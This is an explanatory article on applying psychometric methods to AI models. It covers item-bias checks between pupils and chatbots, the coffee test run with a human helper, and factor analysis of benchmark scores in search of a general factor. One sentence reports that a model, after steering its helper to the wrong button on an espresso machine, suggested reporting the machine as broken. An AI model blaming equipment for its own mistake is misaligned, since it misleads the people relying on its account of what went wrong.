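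An analyst also needs enough test takers in each group. *Beyond the Score*, which describes bias checks on American medical board exams, gives a recommended minimum of 200. Finding 200 people is easy enough. Thousands of language models are publicly available, but Sühr and colleagues point out that many derive from very few originals, so 200 of them may amount to far fewer independent test takers.

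### When the matching score is unfair

The procedure assumes that people and models with the same total score have the same ability. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017), a study of a physics test, states that DIF analysis replaces the assumption that the groups are equally able with the assumption that the total score measures ability accurately.

It is risky to assume that a person and a machine with the same total score are equally able. For example, a test might have 20 verbal questions and 20 that require reading a graph. A person solves 14 verbal questions and 10 graph questions, while a model solves all 20 verbal questions and 4 graph questions. Both score 24, so the analyst places them in the same ability band. If other people and models have similar profiles, the graph questions will look biased against models and the verbal ones against people. Statistics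 alone cannot determine which half is biased, because that depends on whether the test is meant to measure graph reading.

*Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023) found that ChatGPT and high-school students had similar average scores on this physics test. ChatGPT usually explained a sound strategy but then misread the graph. In the researchers' experience, students more often read the graph correctly but use the wrong strategy.

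Analysts try to repair the matching score by removing the questions that show DIF, recalculating the totals and running the check again, a process called "purification". *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees* explains that an unpurified total is a good basis for matching only if no question has DIF or the effects in the two directions cancel out. Purification works best when only a few questions show DIF, but in the imaginary test it might remove all 40.

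In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues used these methods to compare 931 school pupils with six chatbots on a 22-question chemistry test, running each chatbot 20 times. The average scores were close, at about 71 percent for the pupils and 76 percent for the chatbots. But on a question about the conservation of matter, 48 percent of the pupils and 98 percent of the chatbot runs were right. On a question about gas volumes, the figures were 78 and 37 percent.

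The researchers first tested their methods on groups that should show no bias, replacing the chatbots with random samples of pupils 50 times and counting the false alarms. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure raised many, so they relied on logistic regression, which can also detect a question that favours one group at low ability and the other at high ability. It flagged ten of the 22 questions, four as easier for chatbots than for equally able pupils and six as harder. Chemistry experts found that the chatbots did well where a formal rule settled the answer, but had trouble with diagrams that left out the water molecules and with conditions that the wording only implied.

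This is good evidence that similar totals can come from quite different abilities. It is weaker evidence of how many questions are biased, because 120 runs of six chatbots are far from 120 independent test takers. The matching problem also remains. If the diagrams lowered the chatbots' totals, the analysis compared the chatbots with weaker pupils than it should have, which may have made some of the other questions look too easy for them. Also, a chemistry teacher who expects pupils to understand diagrams would not call the diagram questions biased.

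### The same questions in eleven languages

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, measured DIF on a larger scale, though between languages rather than between people and machines. They gave about 100 language models translated versions of the same questions, using the 250 arithmetic word problems of MGSM in 11 languages and a selection of 400 MMLU questions in seven. The quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages served as fixed points, or "anchors". They then checked whether each remaining question was harder or easier than in English, after allowing for the overall difficulty of the language.

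On average, 48.3 percent of the MGSM problems and 31.8 percent of the MMLU questions shifted significantly. A typical significant shift changed a model's chance of answering correctly by roughly 38 percentage points. Swahili had the highest rate of significant shifts on MMLU, at 69 percent, and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM, at 63 percent.

No humans took these tests, so we cannot tell from the percentages how many questions are biased between humans and models. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones, which may handle Swahili better. Still, the study shows that changing how a question is presented can greatly change its difficulty, even when its content stays the same. This matters for any exam written for people and given to a machine in another form, such as a typed description of a picture.

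Overall model rankings were more stable across languages than results on individual questions. Dhar and colleagues used results in one language to choose half of the MGSM problems. In another language, rankings based on that half almost exactly matched those based on the full set, with a typical correlation of about 0.95. A tester who only wants to know which of two models is better at arithmetic may therefore be able to tolerate a good deal of DIF, but a tester who wants to compare a model with people cannot assume this.

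The study also illustrates a kind of bias that DIF analysis cannot detect. The same models took the test in every language. If a model solves a problem in English and fails it in Swahili, the natural explanation is that it had trouble with the language, since its arithmetic ability has not changed. Yet the anchor method counts any difficulty shared equally by all Swahili questions as lower ability, and removes it before looking for DIF. Briggs points out that if every item is biased against a group, no score derived from the test can distinguish that bias from a real difference in ability. An exam could therefore be biased for or against machines to the same degree on every question, and DIF analysis would not flag any of them.

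### Whether a score predicts the same thing for both groups

Using an outside criterion can avoid this problem. In 1968 the psychologist Anne Cleary proposed checking whether the same regression line predicts the criterion from test scores in both groups. She compared Black and white students at American colleges, using entrance test scores to predict their college grades. *ETS Contributions to the Quantitative Assessment of Item, Test, and Score Fairness* (Dorans, 2013) reviews decades of similar work at ETS.

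The study of graduates and models proposed above for coursework marks would be a Cleary test. Suppose that it gave these two lines:

people: job rating = 10 + 0.8 × mark

models: job rating = −10 + 0.8 × mark

If a mark of 80 predicts a rating of 74 for a person but 54 for a model, an employer who used the line fitted to people for everyone would expect too much of every model. The mark would therefore be biased in the models' favour as a basis for hiring. Training exposure could easily produce this result. If both groups followed the same line, an 80 would predict the same rating for a person and a model.

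Cleary's test and measurement invariance check slightly different things, and they can give different results. Imagine a test that measures ability equally well in people, who average 60, and in models, which average 40. Its reliability is 0.8 in both groups, so a fifth of the variation in scores is error. Suppose also that job performance depends only on ability. A person who scores 50 has probably been a little unlucky, and the best estimate of their ability is 60 − 0.8 × 10 = 52. A model that scores 50 has probably been lucky, and the best estimate of its ability is 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 48. The prediction lines therefore differ by 4 points, even though the test is fair as a measurement. The gap would be smaller with a more reliable test.

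The criterion can also be biased. An AI system grading the month of work, for example, might reward length. In Contreras's study, AI judges' ratings of how much unnecessary material a model added correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Employers should at least have people assess the work without knowing who produced it.

### Bodies, borrowed hands and the coffee test

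As a test of intelligence, Hall's coffee test is biased against people paralysed from the neck down and language models without a robot, because others of the same intelligence could pass. The bias is worse than a fixed penalty, such as 15 points off every model's score, which a tester could correct by adding the points back. Test takers who cannot move all score zero, however intelligent they are, so within that group the test's loading on intelligence is zero and the result contains no information about their intelligence.

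DIF analysis cannot reveal this bias from the coffee test alone, because the test has no other questions on which to match people and machines. The tester would need a separate measure of ability that doesn't require hands. Examiners handle a similar problem more directly by providing a scribe for a candidate who cannot hold a pen.

A person with a phone can do the same for a language model. After reading a comment that robots still couldn't go into a new house and make a coffee, one Londoner tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. The Londoner sent photographs of the flat, and Claude replied with written instructions on where to go and what to do.

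Claude first directed its helper to the living room. In the kitchen, it mistook a saucepan for a kettle, a blue Thermos mug for a black French press, and a tub of cocoa for instant coffee, although a jar of real instant coffee stood beside the cocoa. It sensibly asked for a closer photograph of the cocoa. The flat had a kettle, but Claude never asked to see the rest of the kitchen and settled for boiling water in the saucepan. It then misjudged which burner the pan was on. The helper lit the burner Claude had named, waited for it to notice the mistake, and moved the pan when it didn't. The coffee was drinkable after the helper added milk and sugar without being told to.

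Claude did not handle any objects itself, so motor skill explains none of these errors. Most of them came from poor vision, and some from a tendency to make do with whatever was already in the photographs. The experiment therefore shows the causes of failure much more clearly than a film of a robot would. But it was a single trial in one flat, and the helper admitted to occasionally cheating in Claude's favour. The helper also knew how a kitchen works and could make sense of instructions that a robot could not have acted on.

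Other people repeated the exercise in their own homes with later models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview made no real mistakes in one flat. GPT-5.5 finished in six minutes in another, where the kitchen was next to the entrance. Someone who tried Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 said that both failed badly, and that one told its helper to press the wrong button on an espresso machine, then suggested reporting the machine as broken. These attempts can't be used to rank the models, because the kitchens and helpers differed, but they suggest that some models could already manage the planning and recognition in an easy kitchen.

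Using a person as the model's hands also introduces bias, because the model has to request each view and wait for a still photograph, while a person who walks into a kitchen sees most of it at once. One reader of the London experiment proposed the right control, which is to have a human give instructions by text from the same kind of photographs. If people also mistook saucepans for kettles under those conditions, much of the error would be due to the photographs.

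Some would reply that this accommodation removes part of what the test should measure, because acting in the world is part of intelligence. On this view, a person making coffee thinks as she moves. She tilts the jar, sees that the powder has caked, and taps it. Even looking round a room is an action, and Claude did it badly. Sühr and colleagues lend the view some support from the theory of testing, noting that human constructs summarise the behaviour of beings with bodies and social lives. A concept of intelligence taken from people may therefore include more bodily skill than a written test suggests.

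The paralysed person is a problem for the strong form of this reply. Her accident took away nearly all her ability to act, but nobody thinks it made her less intelligent. A weaker form survives, because she had handled jars and kettles for years before the accident and still knows how they behave. A machine that has never handled anything may lack that knowledge. If so, its instructions should show the gap, for example when the lid sticks and the helper asks what to do.

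Testers can therefore run Hall's protocol twice in each kitchen, once with the machine's own body and once with a helper who does only what the machine asks. If the machine succeeds only with the helper, the problem is in its body or how it controls that body, which matters a lot to anyone buying a household robot. If it fails both times, a better gripper alone probably won't enable it to pass.

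## How to test for a general factor in AI models

A single task, such as making coffee, can stand in for many others only if abilities are correlated, and only to the extent that the task depends on what those abilities share. Psychologists look for this shared element, called the general factor or *g*, by giving many people a battery of different tests and analysing how the scores correlate. AI researchers can do the same with many models.

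A system's scores across the battery make up its capability profile. A single profile cannot reveal a general factor, no matter how many tests it covers, because *g* describes how systems differ from one another.

### Choosing the systems

A psychologist can draw a random sample of a country's adults, but AI models have no comparable population. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the set of available models changes much faster than human abilities do.

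The choice of models affects the correlations between tests. Take two tests that correlate at 0.6 across a wide range of models. If a study includes only models with similar scores on one test, which halves the standard deviation of those scores, the correlation falls to about 0.35. If the study adds enough very weak and very strong models to double the standard deviation, the correlation rises to about 0.83. The link between the two abilities is the same in all three cases. Researchers should therefore set their rules for including models before they see any results, for instance by taking every model released in the past year that can run all the tests.

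Researchers also have to account for closely related models. If a sample contains 50 lightly altered copies of one model and 50 of another, and the second original happens to be better at both French and chess, these skills will correlate almost perfectly across all 100, even though the data effectively compare only two models. Kearns recounts that Ilić and Gignac cut a public list of 3,862 models to 591, mostly by using clustering to find redundant ones. An alternative is to keep the related models but calculate the margin of error by resampling whole families instead of single models.

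Correlations from small samples are imprecise. An observed correlation of 0.6 among 200 independent models has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.50 to 0.68. With 20 models, the interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.82. If 200 models descend from 20 originals and have changed little since, the wider interval is more accurate.

### Choosing the tests

If four of a battery's five tests are mathematics competitions, the main factor will be mathematical ability. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives a limit that applies to any battery. Four tests, for example, can capture at most four independent ways in which models differ, and they will miss differences that none of them samples.

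Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores on 133 benchmarks, covering areas such as coding, mathematics, long documents and images. None of the areas they list involves controlling a robot. If researchers found a general factor in these scores, they still would not know how strongly coffee-making depends on it. To find out, they would need to test many independently developed robots on both coffee-making and the other benchmarks.

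The tests must also leave room for scores to differ. If every model scores between 97 and 99 percent, the remaining differences come mostly from luck and faulty questions, and the test will seem unrelated to the others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treats a benchmark as useless for factor analysis once scores barely vary among models from the same period.

When a test is only partly saturated, a change of scale can help. Zeng and Papailiopoulos replace a percentage score *s* with its logit:

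logit = ln(*s* / (100 − *s*))

On this scale, a rise from 50 to 55 percent counts as 0.2, while a rise from 94 to 99 percent counts as 1.8. Both are gains of five percentage points, but the second eliminates five-sixths of the model's remaining errors. Multiple-choice tests need a further correction at the low end, because a model with no ability will score about 25 percent by guessing among four options.

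Missing scores can also make correlations unreliable. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, only 23.3 percent of the possible scores were available, so each correlation comes from a different group of models, sometimes a very small one. With only five models, two unrelated tests will show a correlation above 0.88 or below -0.88 about one time in 20. Running every test on every model under the same conditions is much safer.

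### Four tests and one factor

Suppose that a large study of this kind uses four tests, and that every pair correlates at 0.6. Researchers first put the scores on a common scale, on which the average model scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A one-factor model then has the same form as the equation used to check for bias, without the intercept:

score = loading × *g* + specific part

The specific part covers luck and the skills that only this test requires. If the tests share nothing except *g*, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. Since all the correlations here are 0.6, each loading is the square root of 0.6, or about 0.77, and *g* explains 60 percent of each test's variance. The specific part explains the other 40 percent.

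Many studies use principal component analysis instead. A principal component is a weighted sum of the test scores, and the first component uses the weights that capture the most variance. In this example, it weights the tests equally and has a variance of 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8. The four tests have a total variance of 4, so the first component accounts for 70 percent of it.

The extra 10 percentage points come from the specific parts. *g* contributes 2.4 of the component's variance of 2.8, and the four specific parts contribute the other 0.4, because a sum of test scores includes everything that affects those scores. As Kearns puts it, component analysis implicitly assumes that tests have no errors of their own. Adachi and Trendafilov (2018), in *Some Inequalities Contrasting Principal Component and Factor Analyses Solutions*, showed that component analysis generally extracts more information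 that appears to be common than factor analysis does.

Principal axis factoring, a common method of factor analysis, removes the excess directly. Each test correlates perfectly with itself, so the diagonal of a correlation table contains ones. The method replaces these with estimates of the variance each test shares with the others, which is 0.6 here. The largest factor in the new table has a variance of 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, or 60 percent of the original total. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used this method on 156 models and ten benchmarks.

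*A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* notes that the two techniques often give similar results in practice. Their results converge as the number of tests grows. For example, with ten tests that all correlate at 0.6, the first component accounts for 64 percent of the variance. But the results differ sharply when tests have little in common. The first component of four unrelated tests still accounts for at least 25 percent of the variance, even though they share no common factor.

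The choice also affects what remains after an analyst removes the shared part. In the four-test example, removing *g* leaves the tests uncorrelated, while removing the first component leaves every pair correlated at −0.33. The component is an average of the tests, so each model's remaining scores must add up to zero, and a high one on one test means lower ones elsewhere. With five tests of equal loading, the correlation is −0.25.

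Krakauer removed the first component from five benchmarks that had nearly equal weights on it, and found that the remaining correlations averaged −0.24. Five such benchmarks would produce almost exactly this average if they shared only *g* and involved no trade-offs, so the average alone doesn't support his interpretation that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. Correlations between individual pairs ranged from −0.80 to 0.59, so the benchmarks may still form real groups, although 19 models is a small sample for establishing them.

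### How many factors to keep

Every table of scores has a first component, even if the scores are random numbers, so researchers need a rule for deciding which components to keep. The simplest rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps any component with a variance above 1, the variance of a single test. In a small sample, chance alone often produces such components.

Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, measures how large chance components tend to be. A common version works as follows:

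1. Shuffle the scores on each test among the models, separately for each test, so that any real relation between tests disappears.
2. Calculate the components of the shuffled table.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Keep a real component only if its variance exceeds that of the corresponding shuffled component in at least 95 percent of the repetitions.

Krakauer applied parallel analysis to nine models and six benchmarks. In 5 percent of the shuffles, the first component had a variance above 2.91, nearly half of the total of 6, even though shuffling had destroyed every real relation. The second component of the unshuffled data had a variance of 1.49. The Kaiser criterion would keep this component, but parallel analysis did not, because its variance was below the 1.92 threshold from shuffling.

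That result doesn't rule out a second factor, because nine models are enough to detect only very strong factors. With thousands of models, by contrast, even a minor factor will clear the threshold. Shuffling also treats all the models as independent. If many are near-copies, the threshold will be too low, and the analysis may keep factors that reflect only which models are related.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some known scores, predicted them from the rest using different numbers of factors, and chose the number that gave the smallest error. Too few factors miss real patterns, and too many fit chance variation in the remaining scores. Two factors worked best, including when the researchers used patterns in older models' scores to predict those of newer models. Analysts should rerun any such check without closely related models, because a near-copy's score makes a hidden score easy to guess.

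### Comparing different structures

Tests can all correlate positively with one another, a pattern called a positive manifold, without a single factor behind them. According to an essay on human intelligence in Cato Unbound (2007), explaining such correlations can require any number of dimensions.

For example, a battery might contain two language tests and two spatial tests, with correlations of 0.8 between tests of the same kind and 0.4 between tests of different kinds. All six correlations are positive, and the first component accounts for 65 percent of the variance, almost as much as before. Yet the best single factor predicts a correlation of about 0.53 for every pair, which is 0.27 too low for tests of the same kind and 0.13 too high for tests of different kinds. Researchers who report only the size of the first component will miss this poor fit.

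They should therefore compare several explanations of the same correlations.

| Model | How it explains the correlations |
|---|---|
| One factor | *g* affects every test, and the tests share nothing else |
| Correlated factors | Separate abilities, such as language and spatial ability, affect different tests and correlate with one another |
| Hierarchical | *g* affects the separate abilities, which in turn affect the tests |
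| Bifactor | *g* affects every test directly, and each group of tests also has a factor of its own |

In the example, language and spatial ability correlate at 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. In a hierarchical model, *g* would account for this correlation. If *g* affected both abilities equally, it would explain 40 percent of the variance in each test. The part of language or spatial ability not due to *g* would explain another 40 percent, and the part specific to each test would explain the remaining 20 percent. For predicting untested abilities, the groups matter as much as *g*. A system that scores 2 standard deviations above average on one language test should score about 1.6 above average on the other, but only 0.8 above average on a spatial test.

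Two groups are too few to show that *g* exists, because a single correlation between two abilities could have many explanations. With three groups, a hierarchical model can usually reproduce the correlations between the abilities exactly, so fitting it still doesn't test whether *g* exists. Testing the hierarchical model against the correlated-factors model requires at least four groups, each with several tests.

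The bifactor model usually fits data well because it has more loadings to adjust. Analysts therefore use measures such as the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which reward a close fit but penalise each extra quantity estimated. They should also check the model's predictions for each pair of tests, since a good overall fit can hide serious errors for a few pairs.

### Repeating the analysis

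A factor that appears in one collection of scores may depend on a few unusual models. Krakauer checked for this by leaving out each model in turn and measuring how far the direction of the first component changed. With four benchmarks, it never changed by more than 0.2 degrees. When he added GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek V3 had the most influence on the result, but leaving it out still changed the direction by only 5.6 degrees.

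Researchers should also repeat the analysis with models from other developers and with other tests. If the factor is general, two different batteries should rank the same systems in much the same order. Krakauer notes that *g* factors from independently constructed batteries correlate above 0.95 in people. If a factor from written examinations barely correlated with one from robotics and drawing, it would be much less general.

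### How much one test reveals

Even if a general factor exists, one test gives only a rough estimate of it. In the earlier example of four tests that all correlate at 0.6, each test has a loading of √0.6, or about 0.77. A system that scores 2 standard deviations above average on one of them therefore has an expected *g* of 2 × √0.6, or about 1.55. This estimate has a standard error of √(1 − 0.6), or about 0.63. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent range for the system's *g* runs from roughly 0.3 to 2.8, so the system might be barely above average in general or among the best.

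Adding different tests narrows the range, because their specific parts partly cancel out. When *k* tests all correlate at *r*, the correlation between their sum and *g* is:

√(*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*))

The table applies this formula with *r* = 0.6 to a system whose total score is 2 standard deviations above average.

| Number of tests | Correlation of the sum with *g* | Expected *g* | 95 percent range |
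|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.55 | 0.3 to 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 1.73 | 0.8 to 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 1.85 | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 1.4 to 2.4 |

The calculation for a general factor, *g*, requires tests that share nothing else. Making ten cups of coffee doesn't count as ten tests, because the skills specific to coffee-making affect every cup. Many popular benchmarks also share much more than *g*, such as a multiple-choice format.

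A pass is even less informative than a score. If half of all robots can pass a coffee test with a loading of 0.77, the average *g* of those that pass is only about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. If just one in ten can pass, their average is about 1.4 standard deviations above it. These figures apply to a robot drawn at random from the population, not to one trained for the test.

Nobody has measured the loading for making coffee, and it may also be far lower than 0.77. If it were 0.3, and a test of tax returns had a loading of 0.8, the two tests would correlate at only 0.24. A robot that scored 2 standard deviations above average at making coffee would then be expected to score only about half a standard deviation above average at tax returns.

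### Release date, size and developer

Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, and this can create a general factor out of unrelated abilities. Suppose chess and French have nothing in common, but developers steadily improve both. If release date explains 60 percent of the variance in each, then each correlates with the date at √0.6, or about 0.77. The two abilities therefore correlate with each other at 0.77 × 0.77, or about 0.6.

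Four such abilities would produce exactly the correlations in the worked example, even though the "general factor" would be the release date. The first component would account for 70 percent of the variance, a common factor would explain 60 percent, and every loading would be 0.77.

The assumed 60 percent is realistic. Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores on each of five benchmarks and found that release date explained 47 to 72 percent of the variance. The lowest figure was for a set of school arithmetic problems and the highest was for GPQA Diamond.

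To adjust for date, researchers predict each model's score from its release date and analyse only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. This shows whether a model that is good for its time at chess also tends to be good for its time at French. The correlation that remains is:

adjusted correlation = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁d*r*₂d) / √((1 − *r*₁d²)(1 − *r*₂d²))

Here *r*₁₂ is the original correlation between the two tests, and *r*₁d and *r*₂d are their correlations with the date. For chess and French, the top of the fraction is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the adjusted correlation is zero. If the original correlation were 0.8, the adjusted one would be 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, and the date would explain only part of the original correlation.

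A straight line may not capture the whole trend, because progress can come in jumps. Researchers can also compare models released within a few months of one another. This avoids assuming any particular trend, but leaves far fewer models to analyse.

Model size creates a similar problem, because larger models (those with more parameters, or adjustable numbers) usually score higher on many tests at once. Kearns predicted scores on 19 tasks from the logarithm of model size, using a curve that allows for guessing and levels off near 100 percent. Subtracting these predictions reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48 across 4,395 models. The same adjustment is difficult for many leading models because their makers keep the size secret. Krakauer could find the size of only 13 of his 39 models.

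The relation between scale and ability also differs between developers. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that component scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, with a separate line for each family of models. Fitting a single line to all families would therefore make more efficient training look like unusual ability, so each family needs its own line.

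The simplest way to control for developer is to subtract each company's average score from its models' scores before calculating correlations. A finer adjustment groups models by the base model they were built from. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach with more than 1,500 models, treating the base model as a common cause of scores on different tests. The remaining correlations show whether changes made after the initial training improve several abilities together.

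### Why adjustment can remove real ability

Larger or newer models may have more general ability, so holding size or release date constant could remove part of the difference researchers want to measure. Similarly, twelve-year-olds are better than six-year-olds at reading, arithmetic and planning. Adjusting for age removes this difference, which is sensible when comparing a child with classmates, but the older children are still more able.

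In the four-test example, if *g* is real and model size accounts for half of its variation, adjusting for size would reduce the correlations from 0.6 to about 0.43. If size accounted for all of it, the correlations would fall to zero, even though larger models would still be better at everything.

The same figures could arise if size improved each ability separately, for instance by letting a model store more French words and more chess openings. Correlations alone cannot show which explanation is correct. Kearns treats size as an influence on capabilities, but acknowledges that analyzing existing models cannot establish causation.

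Researchers should report the correlations both with and without adjusting for release date. The unadjusted correlation allows a reasonable guess about a model's French from its chess score alone, while the adjusted one shows what the chess score adds when the release date is already known.

### Results that would count against a general factor

The clearest evidence against a general factor would be correlations close to zero between different kinds of test, in a varied set of independent models, before any adjustment for size or date. The tests would have to be reliable and free of ceiling effects, since poor tests also produce weak correlations. The set of models would also have to be large, because with 20 models an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true value as high as 0.44. With 200 models, the upper limit is about 0.14.

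If the correlations between test scores were strong at first but vanished after researchers removed closely related models, the supposed general factor would have reflected shared ancestry. If they vanished only after researchers adjusted for release date, that would be evidence against a factor that explains differences between models of the same age. Progress over time could still have involved either a general improvement or many separate ones.

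Researchers could also estimate *g* from one battery and use it to predict scores on unfamiliar kinds of test for models released later. If *g* predicted these scores no better than release date and size did, it would be of little use for judging untested abilities. The case for a single factor would also be weaker if its loadings differed greatly between developers' models, because "more *g*" would then mean different things for different systems.

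A second or third factor would count against the one-factor model, but not necessarily against a general factor. Even with a strong *g*, language tests or spatial tests may share variance that *g* doesn't explain. The case against *g* would be much stronger if the separate abilities barely correlated, or if an important group of tests had loadings near zero on *g*.

An uneven profile in a single system is weak evidence for or against a general factor. When two tests correlate at 0.6, about a quarter of systems will have scores on them that differ by more than one standard deviation. A model that excels at mathematics but cannot read a graph is therefore compatible with a general factor. Similarly, a robot that makes good coffee does not show that one exists.

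## What factor studies of language models have found

Researchers have been looking for a general factor in language models since at least 2023. They broadly agree that models that do well on one ability test tend to do well on others, and that a single factor accounts for much of the difference between models. They disagree about how strong that factor is, how many narrower abilities accompany it, and how much it merely reflects a model's size or release date.

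### The first results

In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, and concluded that language models have several distinct abilities. But 29 is a very small sample for 27 tasks, and Kearns points out that the three-factor model fitted the data poorly.

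In the same year, the independent researcher David Ilić posted a preprint reporting that a single factor accounted for 85 percent of the variance in models' test scores. The figure fell to about 66 percent when he revised the work with the psychologist Gilles Gignac. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), they used 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge, and 591 models, half of which had about 7 billion parameters or fewer. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. Among people, mental tests usually correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance.

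Ilić and Gignac expected a hierarchy in which a general factor affects four broad abilities. That model produced negative variances for two of the abilities, which is impossible, and a model with a single factor fitted poorly. They finally accepted a bifactor model, with a general factor affecting all 12 tests, another factor affecting the reading and knowledge tests, and three extra links between pairs of tests. It fits acceptably, but they arrived at it after the planned model had failed, so it needs confirmation with other language models and tests.

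The tests also overlapped in content. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and none measured spatial ability. But similar content doesn't fully explain the correlations. European history correlated at 0.94 with health knowledge, while two sets of elementary mathematics questions correlated at only 0.35. Models averaged about 32 percent on both mathematics sets, and guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so luck probably accounts for part of the differences in those scores.

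Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" to avoid claiming that it was intelligence. Gignac had argued elsewhere that language models' test results may reflect achievement rather than intelligence, because intelligence tests require novelty and the models train on so much material. The joint paper leaves open which of the two the factor reflects.

Also in 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, in *Observational Scaling Laws*, used component analysis to reduce each model's benchmark scores to a few component scores, from which they predicted its performance on other tasks, including work as an agent. Such predictions can be accurate whether or not the components correspond to real abilities.

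### How strong the main dimension is

Later studies also found a dominant dimension in newer models. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, an organisation that tests models and publishes a leaderboard. A single factor explained 75 percent of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, used a 6 July 2026 snapshot of the same leaderboard. The snapshot contained 421 usable "configurations", each a model with a particular setting, such as how long it may reason. Only 96 had scores on all 12 of Zhu's benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, the average correlation was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79 percent of the variance.

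*AGC-Bench* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 81.5 percent of the variance in 83 models' scores across six domains of creativity. The factor accounted for 76.8 percent after the researchers removed differences in fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This suggests that the creativity scores share something besides fluid reasoning, but it could be knowledge or language skill rather than a separate creative ability. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (October 2026) analyses 14 models on 950 measures. The first component explained 80 percent of the variance, compared with 9 percent in shuffled data, and the rest was spread over many small components.

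Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that this score predicts a model's results on the individual benchmarks quite well. But in a component analysis of the underlying data, the first component captured only about half of the variance.

| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor or component |
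|---|---:|---:|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance explained by all factors together |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of total variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% of total variance |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 81.5% of total variance |
| *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* | 14 | 950 | 80% of total variance |
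| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About 50% of total variance |

The percentages in this table come from different calculations, so they do not establish that the general factor is stronger in Krakauer's models than in Epoch's. Some come from factor analysis and others from component analysis, which also counts part of what is specific to each test. Kearns's figure also has a different denominator, the variance that several factors explain together, so an analysis with only one factor would give 100 percent by definition.

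Other choices change the largest factor's share just as much. When Zhu extracted three factors, the largest accounted for 74.5 percent of their common variance. Keeping only one configuration of each model raised this to 90.2 percent, and using ranks instead of scores raised it to 94.5 percent. In Kearns's data, a change of scale reduced the largest share from 72 to 41 percent. In a component analysis of the same data without one task, the largest component accounted for 76 percent of the total variance.

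The choice of models and tests also affects the results. Krakauer's 19 models range from Llama 2, released in July 2023, to the much stronger reasoning models that followed within about two years, and such a wide range strengthens correlations. Epoch's benchmarks include computer games, video and operating a computer, so they have less in common than five written tests. Epoch also had to estimate many missing scores from those of the five most similar models.

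The average correlation between tests is a somewhat better basis for comparison, because it doesn't depend on how the analyst extracts factors. It was 0.64 for Kearns, 0.73 for Ilić and Gignac and 0.79 for Zhu. Krakauer's first component implies an average of about 0.87 on his five tests. All of these exceed the usual human average of roughly 0.48, but part of the gap comes from better measurement. The tests that Ilić and Gignac used had a median of 300 questions and a median reliability of 0.97. If human tests have a reliability of about 0.8, perfect measurement would raise their average correlation to about 0.59. Human tests are also more varied, which lowers their average correlation. Among just the verbal tests of a standard intelligence scale, the average is 0.55 to 0.60.

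### Size and release date

Kearns argues that the largest factor is largely a stand-in for model size. The data, from the public Open LLM Leaderboard on the website Hugging Face, covered 19 kinds of multiple-choice puzzle, such as counting objects, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled items. In an ordinary factor analysis, model size explained 47 percent of the differences between models on the largest factor.

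Kearns then fitted a "structured capabilities model", in which a language model's size influences several abilities, which in turn influence its scores. It also rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for the ceiling at 100 percent. This analysis produced three factors in place of the dominant one, with 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variance. Kearns interprets them as simple counting and parsing, a feel for language and common sense, and the ability to follow many steps. The first improves even in fairly small models, the second comes later, and the third appears mostly in the largest models.

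However, rescaling the scores was enough on its own to produce this split. When Kearns fitted a version that rescaled the scores but left size out, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 percent. This undermines the claim that controlling for size makes the dominant factor disappear, but it also shows how much that factor depends on the units of the scores.

Subtracting the effect of size from each score is a more direct test. This lowered the average correlation, as described earlier, and reduced the variance of the largest dimension by about a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34. Size therefore accounts for some, but not most, of what the tests share in these models.

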